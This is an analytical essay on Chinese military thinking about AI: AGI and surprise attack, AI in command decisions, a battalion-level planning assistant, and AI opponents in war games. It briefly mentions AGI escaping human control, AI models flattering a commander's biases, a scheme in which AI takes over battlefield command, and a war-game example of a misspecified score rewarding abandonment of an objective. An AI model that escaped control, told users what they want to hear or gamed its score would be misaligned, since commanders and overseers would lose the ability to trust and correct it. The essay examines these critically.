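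Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI could end war. They agree that its predictions could prevent many of the misjudgements of other states' strength or will that the historian Geoffrey Blainey saw as the cause of wars. But they argue that not every war starts with a misjudgement, and that machines people cannot understand would create their own "artificial intelligence fog". Leaders with apparently precise predictions might become overconfident and gamble. If AGI helps attackers more than defenders, the best defence may be to strike first, which would make war more likely. They also think AGI would spread more easily than nuclear weapons, and that technological gaps between countries would probably lead them to send immature systems into battle.

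They doubt that AGI would work as the ultimate deterrent. Nobody has used it in war, so a state could easily overestimate what its rival has. The threat would also depend on whether anyone was willing to let AGI fire weapons. AGI might also escape control, and on this point they cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he knows of no case of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent.

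Rong and Hu conclude that war would still mean forcing an enemy to submit, even though machines might do all the fighting, or AGI might use fabricated videos and persuasive language to break a population's will without bloodshed. They also believe that humans must keep control of AI because it cannot fully reproduce "human nature", by which they mean people's culture, history, behaviour and values. For similar reasons they doubt that a language model could rebuild military theory. It could reread the classics, but it has no practical experience of war.

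They end by telling readers to understand AGI, study it deeply and strengthen oversight. They write that the most urgent tasks are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike".

"Surprise strike" translates the Chinese word 突袭. The translator takes it to mean a deliberate attack that exploits AGI, and rules out technological surprise. This follows the word's ordinary military sense. But the government's translators rendered the same word as "surprise" when it followed 技术 ("technology") in the white paper, so the word alone doesn't settle which meaning is intended. The argument fits either reading because it covers both striking first and faster research. An unforeseen attack with AGI would be both a surprise attack and a technological surprise.

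On either reading, Rong and Hu argue for study and supervision. They request no weapon, budget or crash programme, and much of their text consists of questions. The translator found no visible follow-up in later PLA writing, but argues that it would be wrong to assume that nobody at the top of the Chinese system thinks strategically about AGI. Some leaders may do so, but an essay by two academics in the newspaper's theory pages is weak evidence that they do.

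### What *PLA Daily* took from the Iran war

In 2026 *PLA Daily* saw the US-Israeli campaign against Iran as a more immediate reason for urgency. In a commentary reported in the *South China Morning Post* story *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* (Liu, 2026), the newspaper said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point". It said armed forces had for the first time used AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning strikes and assessing the results. It argued that the war had "validated" AI's military potential and that the PLA needed to adopt AI faster to gain an advantage in future wars.

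Rong and Hu wrote about a capability that might appear one day, while the commentary was about tools that an adversary had already used. PLA authors had been proposing the same uses of AI for years, so they can hardly have learned of the technology from the war. At most, they were surprised by how widely the attackers used it. The PLA's problem here is better described as a known gap, which gives officers a stronger reason to buy something than speculation about AGI does.

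The word "validated" still overstates the evidence from the war. Even if an air force uses AI at every stage of a successful campaign, the success may owe more to its aircraft, its intelligence sources or the enemy's weak defences. To measure AI's contribution, analysts would need to know how quickly and accurately the same staffs worked without it, and how often the software was wrong.

According to Liu, the commentary focused on situational awareness, including "active early warning" systems that identify targets, track the enemy and predict its intentions. Such systems could help against a surprise attack by forces China already knows about, but they would do little to reveal a secret weapon, because a program cannot easily recognize something missing from its data.

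### An invented example

The following example uses made-up numbers to show what the fear of surprise can justify. A "unit" stands for any common measure of loss.

Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of making a military breakthrough. If the breakthrough comes and the PLA has not studied the technology beforehand, China loses 100 units. If the PLA has studied it, its officers recognize what is happening and adapt sooner, and the loss falls to 40. The research costs 3 units whether or not the breakthrough comes. It reduces the average loss from 10 units to 4, a reduction of twice what the research costs.

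Suppose the PLA also fields an immature system of its own. If the breakthrough comes, this system cuts the damage further, from 40 units to 20, which prevents another 2 units of damage on average. But it also brings a 5 percent chance of an accident that does 60 units of damage, such as an attack on a friendly ship. Accidents therefore add 3 units of damage on average, more than the system prevents.

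| Policy | Average loss from the breakthrough | Cost of research | Average loss from accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Research only | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Research and hasty deployment | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

On these numbers, the PLA should do the research but hold off on deploying the system. A planner who cares only about the worst outcome should do the same, because research alone risks a loss of at most 43 units. Doing nothing could lose 100, and deploying early could lose 83 if the breakthrough and the accident both happened.

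Other numbers would reverse the result. Research would no longer be worthwhile if the chance of a breakthrough were below 5 percent, or if it reduced the damage by less than 30 units. Deployment would become worthwhile if testing brought the chance of an accident below one in thirty, if an accident did less than 40 units of damage, or if the breakthrough were more than 15 percent likely. The last condition is one reason why armies at war field unfinished weapons. The example leaves out the price of the system, which would make deployment harder to justify.

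Nobody knows the real values. Rong and Hu predict that countries will deploy immature AGI weapons, and a Hoover Institution paper warns that rivalry between the two militaries may lead to compromises on safety. Both are reasons to take accidents seriously, but neither shows whether the chance of an accident is 5 percent or 0.5 percent. Tests and exercises could narrow that range, so some of the research money should go to them before anyone decides on deployment.

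### How precautions can make the danger worse

The example also assumes that the rival does not react to China's actions. But each state may see the other's precautions as preparations for an attack and respond with more of its own, a problem known as the security dilemma. If Chinese research led the United States to speed up its work, so that the chance of a breakthrough rose from 10 to 17.5 percent, the research would have no net benefit. Deployment could be much worse. If fielding the system raised the chance of a war with losses of 1,000 units by one percentage point, the average loss would rise by 10 units, more than all the losses in the third row of the table.

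This could happen without either side wanting a war. A government that believes its rival could disable its command network within minutes has a reason to attack before that happens. The rival can work this out, so it has a reason to attack even earlier.

Some Chinese authors think that AI will reward striking first. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a report by the US research organization CNA, reviewed 52 articles that Chinese official media published between October 2017 and December 2020. Three-quarters came from outlets affiliated with the PLA. One writer called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war. Another proposed placing autonomous weapons across a wide area in advance, to wait in hiding and then attack together.

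Some of these writers also expected more wars, because robots reduce casualties and the expense of fighting and could help weak states and terrorists against stronger opponents. Others disagreed because they thought a war with AI could be as destructive as a nuclear war, and that its effects would spread so far through a connected world that states would agree to restrain it.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer that the PLA may seek a first-mover advantage over the United States once a conflict has begun. That is possible, but their passage on first strikes cites only four articles, none of which is an order or an official plan. In the white paper, the government promises that "we will not attack unless we are attacked" and that it will never use nuclear weapons first. But the paper also allows offensive action at the operational and tactical levels, so the promise does not rule out striking an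 enemy's forces early once the leadership judges that a war has started.

CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* covers 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. These experts generally expected AI to undermine strategic stability, a condition in which neither side sees an advantage in striking first or building up its arsenal. Most often they feared that AI would cause miscalculation or escalation, or make it harder to retaliate after an attack. They worried that American AI could overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose command systems to attack and leave less time to respond. Their examples included the American AGM-158C anti-ship missile and software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks by itself.

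They also tended to overestimate U.S. capabilities, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compares this with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. A planner who makes this mistake overestimates the probability of a rival's breakthrough and buys precautions against a weapon that does not exist. The rival then sees the precautions and may respond by building weapons of its own.

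According to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, many of the experts in Bresnick's study also feared escalation, possibly even to nuclear war. An article in Lawfare quotes PLA-affiliated authors who warn that autonomous systems could push opponents toward "infinite escalation" in a crisis, but adds that such papers should not be treated as authoritative PLA guidance.

Chinese scholars disagree about how serious a nuclear danger military AI poses. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue that American use of AI in conventional and nuclear forces could provoke pre-emptive nuclear strikes and an arms race. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) expected AI to strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence without disturbing the stability that nuclear weapons provide. They saw the neural networks of the time as tools that process data by explicit rules and make existing forces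 more effective.

AI's effect on the nuclear balance depends largely on whether it can find the weapons a country would use to retaliate. China moves some of its missiles on trucks so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at once. If software could track every truck, a first strike might look feasible, and Ding and Jiang would have good reason to worry. If enough trucks stayed hidden, an attacker would still face nuclear retaliation however good its other AI was, and Jia and Wang would be right about the nuclear balance. A conventional war could escalate in either case.

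### Precautions that alarm a rival less

The PLA still has reasons to study these technologies. An army that doesn't understand a technology is more likely to panic when a rival demonstrates it. Research also threatens a rival less than deployed weapons do, though outsiders cannot always tell them apart. Researchers who want to learn how to stop a drone swarm have to build one, and a satellite photograph of the test will not show why they built it.

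Better intelligence would help leaders avoid both missing a real weapon and fearing an imaginary one, but they can still misread or ignore what their agencies tell them. Langan Riekhof and Lin recount that, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers prevented US agencies from sharing what they knew. In 2002 the same agencies concluded that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but US forces found none after the invasion. A PLA analyst who doubts a report about a new American weapon therefore needs to be able to say so.

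The PLA can also choose precautions that give nobody a reason to strike first. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found Chinese writers worrying that AI depends on electricity, networks and command centres, all of which an enemy can attack. Backup power, spare communications and headquarters that can work without AI would reduce what an enemy gained by attacking early. These precautions would also limit the damage from an unforeseen invention, and they threaten other countries far less than autonomous weapons lying in ambush near those countries' ports.

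CSET recommends that the United States show restraint with systems such as one that would autonomously track Chinese missile trucks, and that it pursue negotiations and confidence-building measures, which let each side check or predict what the other is doing. But it also advises Washington to limit the PLA's access to data, skilled people and advanced chips. Those limits may preserve the American lead, yet they would also widen the generation gap that Chinese writers cite as a reason to hurry. Ding and Jiang's advice has the same tension. They want China to cooperate with the United States and help build global rules for military AI while vigorously developing its own capacity for intelligentized war.

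Communication between the two states will not reveal a secret breakthrough, but it can let a government explain that a drone malfunctioned or that an alarming test was an exercise. In a crisis, such an explanation could matter more than knowing whose AI was better, because a commander who mistakes an accident for a first strike may believe he has only minutes to respond.

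## AI in operational planning and command decisions

A commander with only minutes to respond depends on his staff to collect reports, work out options and turn his decision into orders. Chinese authors mostly want AI to do parts of this work faster. Some also expect it to take over the commander's role one day.

Published work on AI for PLA planning and command describes systems at very different stages. Some exist only as requests for bids and others as laboratory prototypes. A fielded system is one that troops use in their normal work.

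### The staff's work, step by step

In a hypothetical operation, a brigade must cross a river before dawn. The enemy holds the far bank. The brigade could cross at three places, but it has bridging equipment for only one.

The staff first gathers information, such as drone video, intercepted radio calls and the depth of the water. Some *PLA Daily* writers in Takagi's study wanted language models to extract useful facts from public sources in real time. PLA units have asked companies for similar tools. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study of procurement documents, lists requests for software that would translate foreign audio and video as it streams, recognize the voices of key leaders and match intelligence from several sources by target location. An officer would still have to decide what the brigade most needs to know.

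Next the staff judges the situation. Enemy tanks have moved towards the northern crossing site, either to defend it or perhaps to mislead the brigade. Some *PLA Daily* authors expect future AI to work out an enemy's intentions, but prototypes do less. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives sample answers from a language model for command and control. When a user asks for the steps in reaching a commander's decision, the model's list starts with analysing the opponent, assessing threats and targets, and drafting plans. These are general steps, and knowing them would not tell the staff what the tanks are doing. Li Minghai, the National Defense University scholar, would leave high-level decisions that need some "artistry" to people, and seeing through a deception is probably one of them.

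The staff then drafts courses of action. For now, several *PLA Daily* authors expect AI only to help write, simulate and improve plans. One prototype is Aiwu, from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. Defense One (2025) reports that it combines a language model with a virtual assistant for planning tasks inside command software. *Aiwu Large Model+*, by its developers Cui, Gao and colleagues, reports that it is good at handling several kinds of input and at understanding military terms in particular tasks. Neither ability shows that its plans would work. Cui also co-wrote the paper by Qiu and colleagues, so the two prototypes are not independent signs of progress.

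*PLA Daily* articles propose that staff use AI when comparing options, to predict how likely each action is to succeed and to suggest changes to the risky ones. The commander would then choose. Software might give the northern site a 60 percent chance of success and the southern site 70 percent. But the PLA lacks recent combat data, so such figures would have to come largely from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars.

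The staff next turns the decision into orders, telling the artillery, for example, what to hit and when. Norinco, a Chinese arms manufacturer, sells a product that automates much of this work. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes the product, the Intelligent Precision Strike System, in a PLA exercise. The system sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield and track targets, drew up strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. This is better evidence than a laboratory paper, but one exercise does not show that the system is standard equipment, and the list of functions does not show who approved each strike.

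Once the crossing begins, the plan has to change with events. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) built a prototype to do this using DeepSeek-V3, a language model developed in China. It makes an overall plan, evaluates the original tasks and updates them. They report that it planned well and followed instructions in their experiments. Writers in *PLA Daily* want AI to track the condition of every unit and weapon and suggest when to move them. The commander could reject any suggestion, but would have little time to examine each one if a new one arrived every minute.

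### Human-machine collaborative decision-making

PLA authors widely expect people and machines to share operational planning and command decisions. Iida calls this "human-machine collaborative decision making", in which AI and human officers command together and each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Machines are fast, precise and tireless, while people are more creative and flexible.

Dong Jianmin argued in 2019 that armies would have to use AI in command decisions. In his view, the human brain and senses cannot absorb huge amounts of constantly changing battlefield information, so a commander who decides without its help will decide too late. He also thought that the vertical chain of command, from the high command down to units in the field, would no longer be viable. His point about speed is convincing for a missile attack, but much less so for a river crossing that a staff has all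 night to plan.

Authors disagree about how closely people and machines should work together. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors call today's command systems "external tools of the human brain". They expect a future "command brain" (指挥大脑) to extend the human brain and fuse with it. A commander can put a tool aside, but she may find it hard to tell which part of a decision was hers if software has already selected the reports, defined the problem and written the options.

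Besides shared decisions, Li Minghai describes a "cloud brain" that would connect scattered units and keep working after a cyberattack by quickly reconfiguring its network. He also speculates that AI with growing self-awareness, which nobody has built, might eventually make strategic decisions with no human involvement.

Yuan Yun and two colleagues, writing in *PLA Daily* in April 2019, gave the clearest division of authority. Yuan worked at the Academy of Military Sciences. They divided decisions by level:

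- At the tactical level, they would give AI command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence, where human reactions are too slow. People would take direct command if the action were politically sensitive, had a special objective or took place in complex conditions.
- In campaigns, which link many actions across a wider area, AI could take over part of the planning, target selection and allocation of tasks and resources.
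- At the strategic level, people would decide on personnel, when fighting starts and stops, and the use of weapons that could cause mass casualties. AI would only assist, however good it became.

In the river crossing, software could therefore fire at missiles heading for the bridge, but a person would have decided to start the war. Exceptions are harder to handle. If an aircraft from a country outside the war approached the bridge, shooting it down would be politically sensitive, so a person should decide. But somebody has to recognize the aircraft first, and Yuan and his colleagues gave the decision to a machine because people were too slow.

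Iida finds no consensus on how to divide roles between humans and AI, and notes that authors had not settled on a term. He lists 人机共同决策, 人机混合决定 and 人机共同决定, which all mean a joint or mixed decision by people and machines. The first and last differ by a single character, so the vocabulary is weak evidence of disagreement. Yuan and Li disagree much more clearly, since Yuan would always keep people in charge of strategy and Li can imagine AI taking it over.

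*PLA Daily* has continued to reassure its readers that AI will not replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (August 2026), Lim called this a promise the newspaper may no longer be able to keep.

### Three phases, from adviser to commander

In 2023 *PLA Daily* also published a scheme, summarized by Takagi, in which AI takes over command in three stages. In the first stage, AI would improve human decisions. A language model trained on many ancient wars would answer a commander's questions about similar cases while she analysed her mission. In the second, she would give the model her guidance, and it would write reconnaissance plans, firing plans and even the entire operational plan. In the third, AI would work throughout planning and combat and would dominate battlefield decisions.

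The scheme is only an outline. The table applies one reading of it to the river crossing.

| Decision | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the crossing must achieve | Commander and her superiors | Commander and her superiors | Commander and her superiors |
| Which plans to consider | Staff, using past cases supplied by AI | AI, following the commander's guidance | AI |
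| Which plan to adopt | Commander | Commander, choosing among AI drafts | AI |
| When to start | Commander | Commander | AI, unless a person has reserved the decision |
| What to do if the enemy destroys the bridge | Commander | Commander, perhaps with a new AI draft | AI |

In phase one the commander keeps all her formal authority, but the model influences her through the cases it selects. If she already favours the northern site, the model might show her only crossings where a similar choice succeeded. *PLA Daily* has warned about models that change facts to suit a user's biases, as Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

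In phase two she can still reject every plan, but she loses control over the options that never reach her. A good staff officer might have suggested crossing at two sites with boats and leaving the bridge for later. If the model does not produce that plan, she may not think of it herself.

How AI planning affects a commander's control depends largely on how the time it saves is used. Suppose the staff takes six hours to write a plan and a model takes five minutes. The commander could spend the remaining hours looking for mistakes, and would then have more control than before. But her superiors might tell her to start the operation six hours earlier, and she would have to approve a plan that nobody had properly checked.

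In phase three, the commander also loses formal authority. If shells destroyed the bridge at four in the morning, the system could send the brigade to another site and order artillery fire on the road leading to it. The commander might learn of both orders only after the guns had fired. A laboratory at the National Defense University has given a program supreme command in computer war games but strictly confines it there, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*.

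Besides AI's high exam scores, *PLA Daily* authors cited DeepMind's AlphaZero as a reason to expect such a takeover. AlphaZero defeated AlphaGo after learning only from games against itself, and they inferred that AI could likewise predict future wars without learning from human experience of war. But Go has fixed rules, so AlphaZero practised under the same conditions as in a real game. In a simulated river crossing, a programmer has to decide how quickly engineers repair a bridge under fire. If that estimate is wrong, the system may learn tactics that fail in a real crossing, even after millions of practice battles.

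Takagi also found authors who doubted that enough computing power was available. A battlefield network has an enormous number of connected parts, and AI that had to learn from their interactions within minutes or seconds might need quantum computers.

The scheme was proposed in a newspaper article and is not a timetable. In June 2024, Bresnick noted that the PLA had still not released official guidance on exactly how AI fits into intelligentized warfare.

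In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on two articles in *China Military Science* by writers with more standing than most. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote one of them. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of the report, Zhu wants the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data and display the battlefield in real time. Algorithms would then produce the best plans, and AI would automate decisions as events unfold. Scholars at Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology are more cautious in the other article. They want to strengthen joint decisions by people and machines, with algorithms and big data helping commanders process information and develop plans.

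The second article fits the first two phases. Zhu's proposal could reach the third, depending on which decisions he would automate, since letting software aim a gun at an incoming missile is very different from letting it move a brigade. His rank and the journal make his article good evidence that senior people take automated command seriously. But he runs a university, and his proposal is neither a request for bids nor a working system.

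### The battalion-level assistant

The best-known Chinese prototype of this kind is the National University of Defense Technology's assistant for battalion commanders. A team led by Bo Huang described it on 12 March 2026 in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). The *South China Morning Post* then reported on it, and other news sites repeated the story with important differences.

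The assistant combines a large language model with a changing map of the battlefield. It mainly identifies "critical information requirements", the unknowns on which a mission's success depends. This makes it more useful than a program that only summarizes reports, because tired staff can easily overlook what nobody has reported.

The researchers tested the assistant in a simulated amphibious landing and compared it with five military experts, who averaged 12 years' service and had experience in amphibious warfare research. As troops moved inland, the assistant detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move. It checked this against military doctrine and found that it had no information about the enemy's reserves, which might be waiting in ambush.

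The reports differ on what the AI did next. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* reports that it recommended sending reconnaissance units to look for the reserves, while La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) reports that it assigned the units itself. A commander can refuse a recommendation, so the AI is a decision support system in the first account but has taken over part of command in the second. DonanımHaber's *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı* also describes a recommendation, which makes the first account more likely.

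The best-known result is a 43 percent gain in speed, but reports differ on what was compared. According to CW Pakistan, the assistant let the command team act 43 percent faster than before. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the AI itself decided 43 percent faster than experienced commanders. A battalion commander could learn what she might gain from using the assistant only from the first version, which compares people with and without it.

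The 43 percent figure is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the assistant cuts the time a team needs or that it raises the team's speed. Suppose a team normally takes ten minutes to observe, understand, decide and act. Cutting the time by 43 percent, as DonanımHaber reports, would reduce this to 5 minutes 42 seconds, while raising the speed by 43 percent would reduce it to about seven minutes.

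The researchers also simulated communications jamming, and the assistant scored over 90 percent. CW Pakistan and DonanımHaber describe this as accuracy in recalling vital data, while The Defense Post describes it as accuracy in identifying relevant information. The confusion may come from the word "recall", which in machine learning means the share of relevant items that a system finds. If 20 facts mattered and the assistant found 18, its recall would be 90 percent, even if it also flagged 100 facts that didn't matter. A commander would want to know about those false alarms and who decided which facts were vital, but CW Pakistan doesn't explain either.

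Under any of these interpretations, the score measures how well the assistant handled information, so it does not mean that 90 percent of its decisions were right.

### What five experts and one landing can show

Five experts can be enough to detect a large gain in speed. If each had done the task with and without the assistant, and the assistant made no difference, the chance of all five being faster with it would be one in 32. The size of the gain would be much less certain, because one unusually slow expert can greatly change an average of five.

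Rare but serious mistakes are much harder to detect in a test this small. Five perfect results would be very weak evidence of safety, because a system that caused a disaster in 45 percent of landings would still complete five in a row without one about one time in twenty.

The experts had experience in amphibious warfare research, but not necessarily recent practice in commanding a battalion. Officers who command one every day might be faster. The developers also ran the test themselves. They knew what their system was good at and could have unintentionally chosen a scenario that suited it.

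A simulation also cannot show how a real enemy would respond. An opponent who knew that the assistant always looked for missing reserves could plant false signs of them to draw the battalion's scouts to the wrong place, and faster decisions would only send them there sooner.

The developers acknowledge some limits. The assistant depends heavily on historical data and may struggle with situations that have no precedent. They trained it for beach landings and have not fully tested it in cities or mountains. It also has nothing to refer to when a commander is new or has no recorded decisions, which is called a "cold start" problem.

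### Is the assistant in use?

CW Pakistan's headline says China "deploys" the assistant, and the article describes it as part of frontline operations. The *South China Morning Post* wrote more cautiously that the military has "reportedly deployed" the system, according to the opening lines reproduced in 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*. The Defense Post mentions only testing.

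The claim seems to rest on the paper's statement that the team had embedded the assistant in a command information platform capable of supporting battalion-level operations. A laboratory can connect a program to a copy of such a platform without any battalion receiving the program. CW Pakistan names no unit that uses the assistant and no exercise with troops that included it. On this evidence, the assistant is a prototype that its developers have connected to command software.

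An earlier, disputed story about a paper in the same journal is a reason to treat the 2026 story with caution. In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and named the technology company Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 percent in Hong Kong the following Monday, erasing about 36 billion Hong Kong dollars in market value. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputed that the paper showed any link between the company and the PLA. The 2026 story may still be right, but the Baidu case shows that a newspaper's reading of one technical paper can have large effects even when that reading is disputed.

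The PLA may well have fielded other command software that uses AI without outsiders noticing. Nouwens (2025) concludes in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces.

### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Procurement requests give a broader view of what PLA units want. Probasco and her colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and language models to find the documents and a language model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese text of the requests they analysed.

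Some requests concern decisions well above battalion level. Units wanted software to predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters from news, social media and business data. One request was for help with "programmatic planning" by operational-level commanders in response to major events. Others were for help allocating resources and setting military objectives. Yuan and his colleagues would leave the most important of these decisions to people, which is compatible with the requests for support.

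Other requests dealt with control in battle, including one for a system that could direct more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for help finding, locating and tracking targets, and a few were for software to assess the damage after a strike. The PLA's targeting requests were therefore mostly about gathering information, the staff's first task, rather than choosing what to attack.

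Many of the budgets were small, and companies often had only three to six months to deliver. The study reasonably takes this as a sign of experiments and prototypes, and it found no requests for major weapons systems. The PLA was trying to reach companies that had not worked for it before, so the documents may contain little about secret projects or the work of established defence firms. The documents are no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually, so its findings are hard to check.

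The CSET researchers drew bolder conclusions in a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, republished by QOSHE as *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). They wrote that their analysis shows the PLA "is delivering", citing its development of drone swarms as an example. But the PLA's requests don't show that anything was delivered. CSET has also examined 2,857 contract award notices from the same two years. Awards are better evidence because they show that the PLA has chosen a supplier, but the supplier may still deliver late or build something that officers refuse to use.

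The article also warns that the PLA may use AI as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". The requests cannot establish that motive, since they describe what the software should do, not why the PLA wants it. If the PLA does plan this, the battalion assistant's cold-start problem is an obstacle, because an assistant that relies on a commander's past decisions will be least useful to new commanders, who are also the least likely to notice bad advice.

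## AI in war games and exercises

A simulated landing was the natural test for the battalion assistant because the PLA has no recent real landing to take data from. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and a soldier who was 18 then would now be about 65. The PLA has since patrolled against pirates and sent peacekeepers abroad, but neither prepares it much for fighting another great power. Kania's 2019 China Brief article, *Learning Without Fighting*, described intense concern about "peace disease", the complacency of an army that has not had to fight.

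The old ideal is to learn war by fighting it (在战争中学习战争). Simulation is a peacetime alternative in which a commander can lose a landing, change the plan and try again the next day.

### War games, simulations and field exercises

In a war game, players on opposing sides make decisions and deal with the results, but no actual forces take part. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, take this definition from the war-gaming expert Peter Perla. The players may need only a map, counters and dice.

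A computer simulation uses a model to calculate events, such as how many missiles get past a ship's defences. It can run without any players. In many war games, players give the orders and a simulation calculates the losses.

In a field exercise, real troops use real equipment on real ground. Suppose an officer orders a battalion onto a transport ship. She can learn from a war game that she sent it to the wrong beach. A field exercise will reveal that the battalion's new vehicles are too wide for the ship's ramp, whereas a war game will reveal this only if somebody has already measured them and put the figure into the model.

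The PLA trains with real troops, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. Kania's slide presentation *Learning without Fighting*, which shares its title with her article, describes live exercises that were gradually becoming less scripted and more demanding. The PLA had also begun to use virtual reality to prepare soldiers psychologically, and was exploring ways to combine all three kinds of training.

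### Hu Xiaofeng and the case for an AI opponent

Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's missile programme, led early efforts to bring simulation into the Chinese military. By the late 1980s PLA researchers were trying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists. Computerized war games followed in the 1990s, but Black and Darken report that leaders distrusted them and found them clunky.

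The PLA tried again in 2007, when Hu Xiaofeng, the general who later wrote about AGI with Rong Ming, began promoting computer war games at the National Defense University. The university launched its first system around 2014. Hu became one of the PLA's best-known teachers. Xi signed the order for one of his military awards, and by 2020 Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform.

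The university wanted commanders to practise making decisions as conditions changed, which they could not do in a classroom discussion. Such practice requires a good opponent. In PLA exercises, the blue force plays the enemy and is usually modelled on an advanced military such as that of the United States. China Brief reports that Hu was exploring how to bring AI into war games, and argues that a more capable AI blue force could make them better for training and for judging the military balance against a powerful adversary.

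PLA officers who play the American side in war games attended the same academies as their opponents, so both sides may overlook the same options. The American strategist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. Black and Darken, who quote him, hope that AI players with their own goals will be less bound by military habit. An AI player can also repeat a battle thousands of times, whereas human players get tired and may worry about embarrassing a general.

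An AI blue force trained in a Chinese simulator can surprise its opponents without fighting like an American commander. It will use whatever moves the simulator allows, including ones that American law, allies or politics would rule out. It is therefore more convincing as practice against the unexpected than as a forecast of what the United States would do. It is weaker still as a measure of the military balance, because that depends on how well each side's weapons work, and the program's designers have to supply the figures for that.

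### How self-play works

AlphaZero, the program that beat AlphaGo, learned entirely by self-play, which works like this:

1. The program starts with more or less random choices and plays both sides of a game.
2. When the game ends, it scores the outcome, for example 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
3. It adjusts its choices, so that moves which tended to lead to wins become more likely and the others less likely.
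4. It plays again with the improved version on both sides, and repeats the process thousands or millions of times.

In a simple game, one copy of a program lands on an eastern or a western beach, and another copy can guard only one of them. At first the defending copy happens to guard the east in 70 games out of 100. Landings in the west succeed more often, so the attacking copy goes west more often. The defending copy then loses in the west and shifts its guard there. The two may keep switching for a while, but if the beaches are equally useful, a well-designed program learns to be unpredictable without any human example, choosing each beach about half the time.

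Self-play can train an AI without records of past battles, but it requires a simulator that resembles war and a score that reflects what the commander wants.

### What a war game adds to Go

A war game, unlike Go, hides much of the enemy's force, so the program has to choose its moves with incomplete information.

A Go player chooses from at most 361 points each turn, but a commander who can give any of ten orders to each of 20 units has 10²⁰ possible combinations, too many for any program to try them all. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, reported that conventional learning methods handle this complexity poorly. He designed a hierarchy of AI agents that divides a battle into smaller problems, much as a military chain of command does. The full hierarchy did not improve performance in initial tests, but a simpler change, giving each agent a more detailed view of nearby areas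 than of distant ones, did help.

The rules are also open to dispute. Honest experts can disagree about how often a particular missile would get through a ship's defences, and they can't settle the question without a battle.

War also has no agreed scoring system. In another invented example, a company of ten vehicles has to hold a bridge. The designer gives the program 10 points for each enemy vehicle it destroys and deducts 10 for each vehicle it loses, but forgets to give it any points for holding the bridge.

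| Tactic | Enemy vehicles destroyed | Own vehicles lost | Chance of holding the bridge | Average score, no bridge bonus | With an 80-point bonus | With a 200-point bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw and ambush | 5 | 1 | 0% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Defend, but retreat if losses mount | 6 | 5 | 50% | 10 | 50 | 110 |
| Fight to the last vehicle | 7 | 10 | 90% | −30 | 42 | 150 |

Without a bonus, self-play will teach the program to abandon the bridge very skilfully, and its score will look excellent. With a bonus of 80 points, it defends the bridge sensibly, but with 200 it sacrifices the whole company. On these numbers, the sensible defence scores highest only if the bonus is between 60 and 100 points.

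The bonus sets how many vehicles the bridge is worth losing. A commander might sacrifice the entire company for one bridge and no vehicles for another, depending on who needs to cross. A programmer who chooses one number for every battle makes that decision for the commander.

### Prophet, Mozi and the virtual commander

In September 2017 a program called Prophet 1.0 (先知1.0) debuted at a forum on AI and war games at the National Defense University. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body, had developed it. It beat human teams seven games to one without human help, and in December it beat top teams three to one.

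If the two sides had been equally good, the program would have won at least seven games out of eight only about one time in 28, so the first result is fairly strong evidence that it was better at this game. The second result is much weaker evidence, because an equal player would win at least three games out of four nearly a third of the time. Both scores come from Chinese news reports cited by China Brief, not from a technical paper. They don't show whether the program planned better than the people or just gave its orders faster. The early contests also used fairly simple land warfare scenarios.

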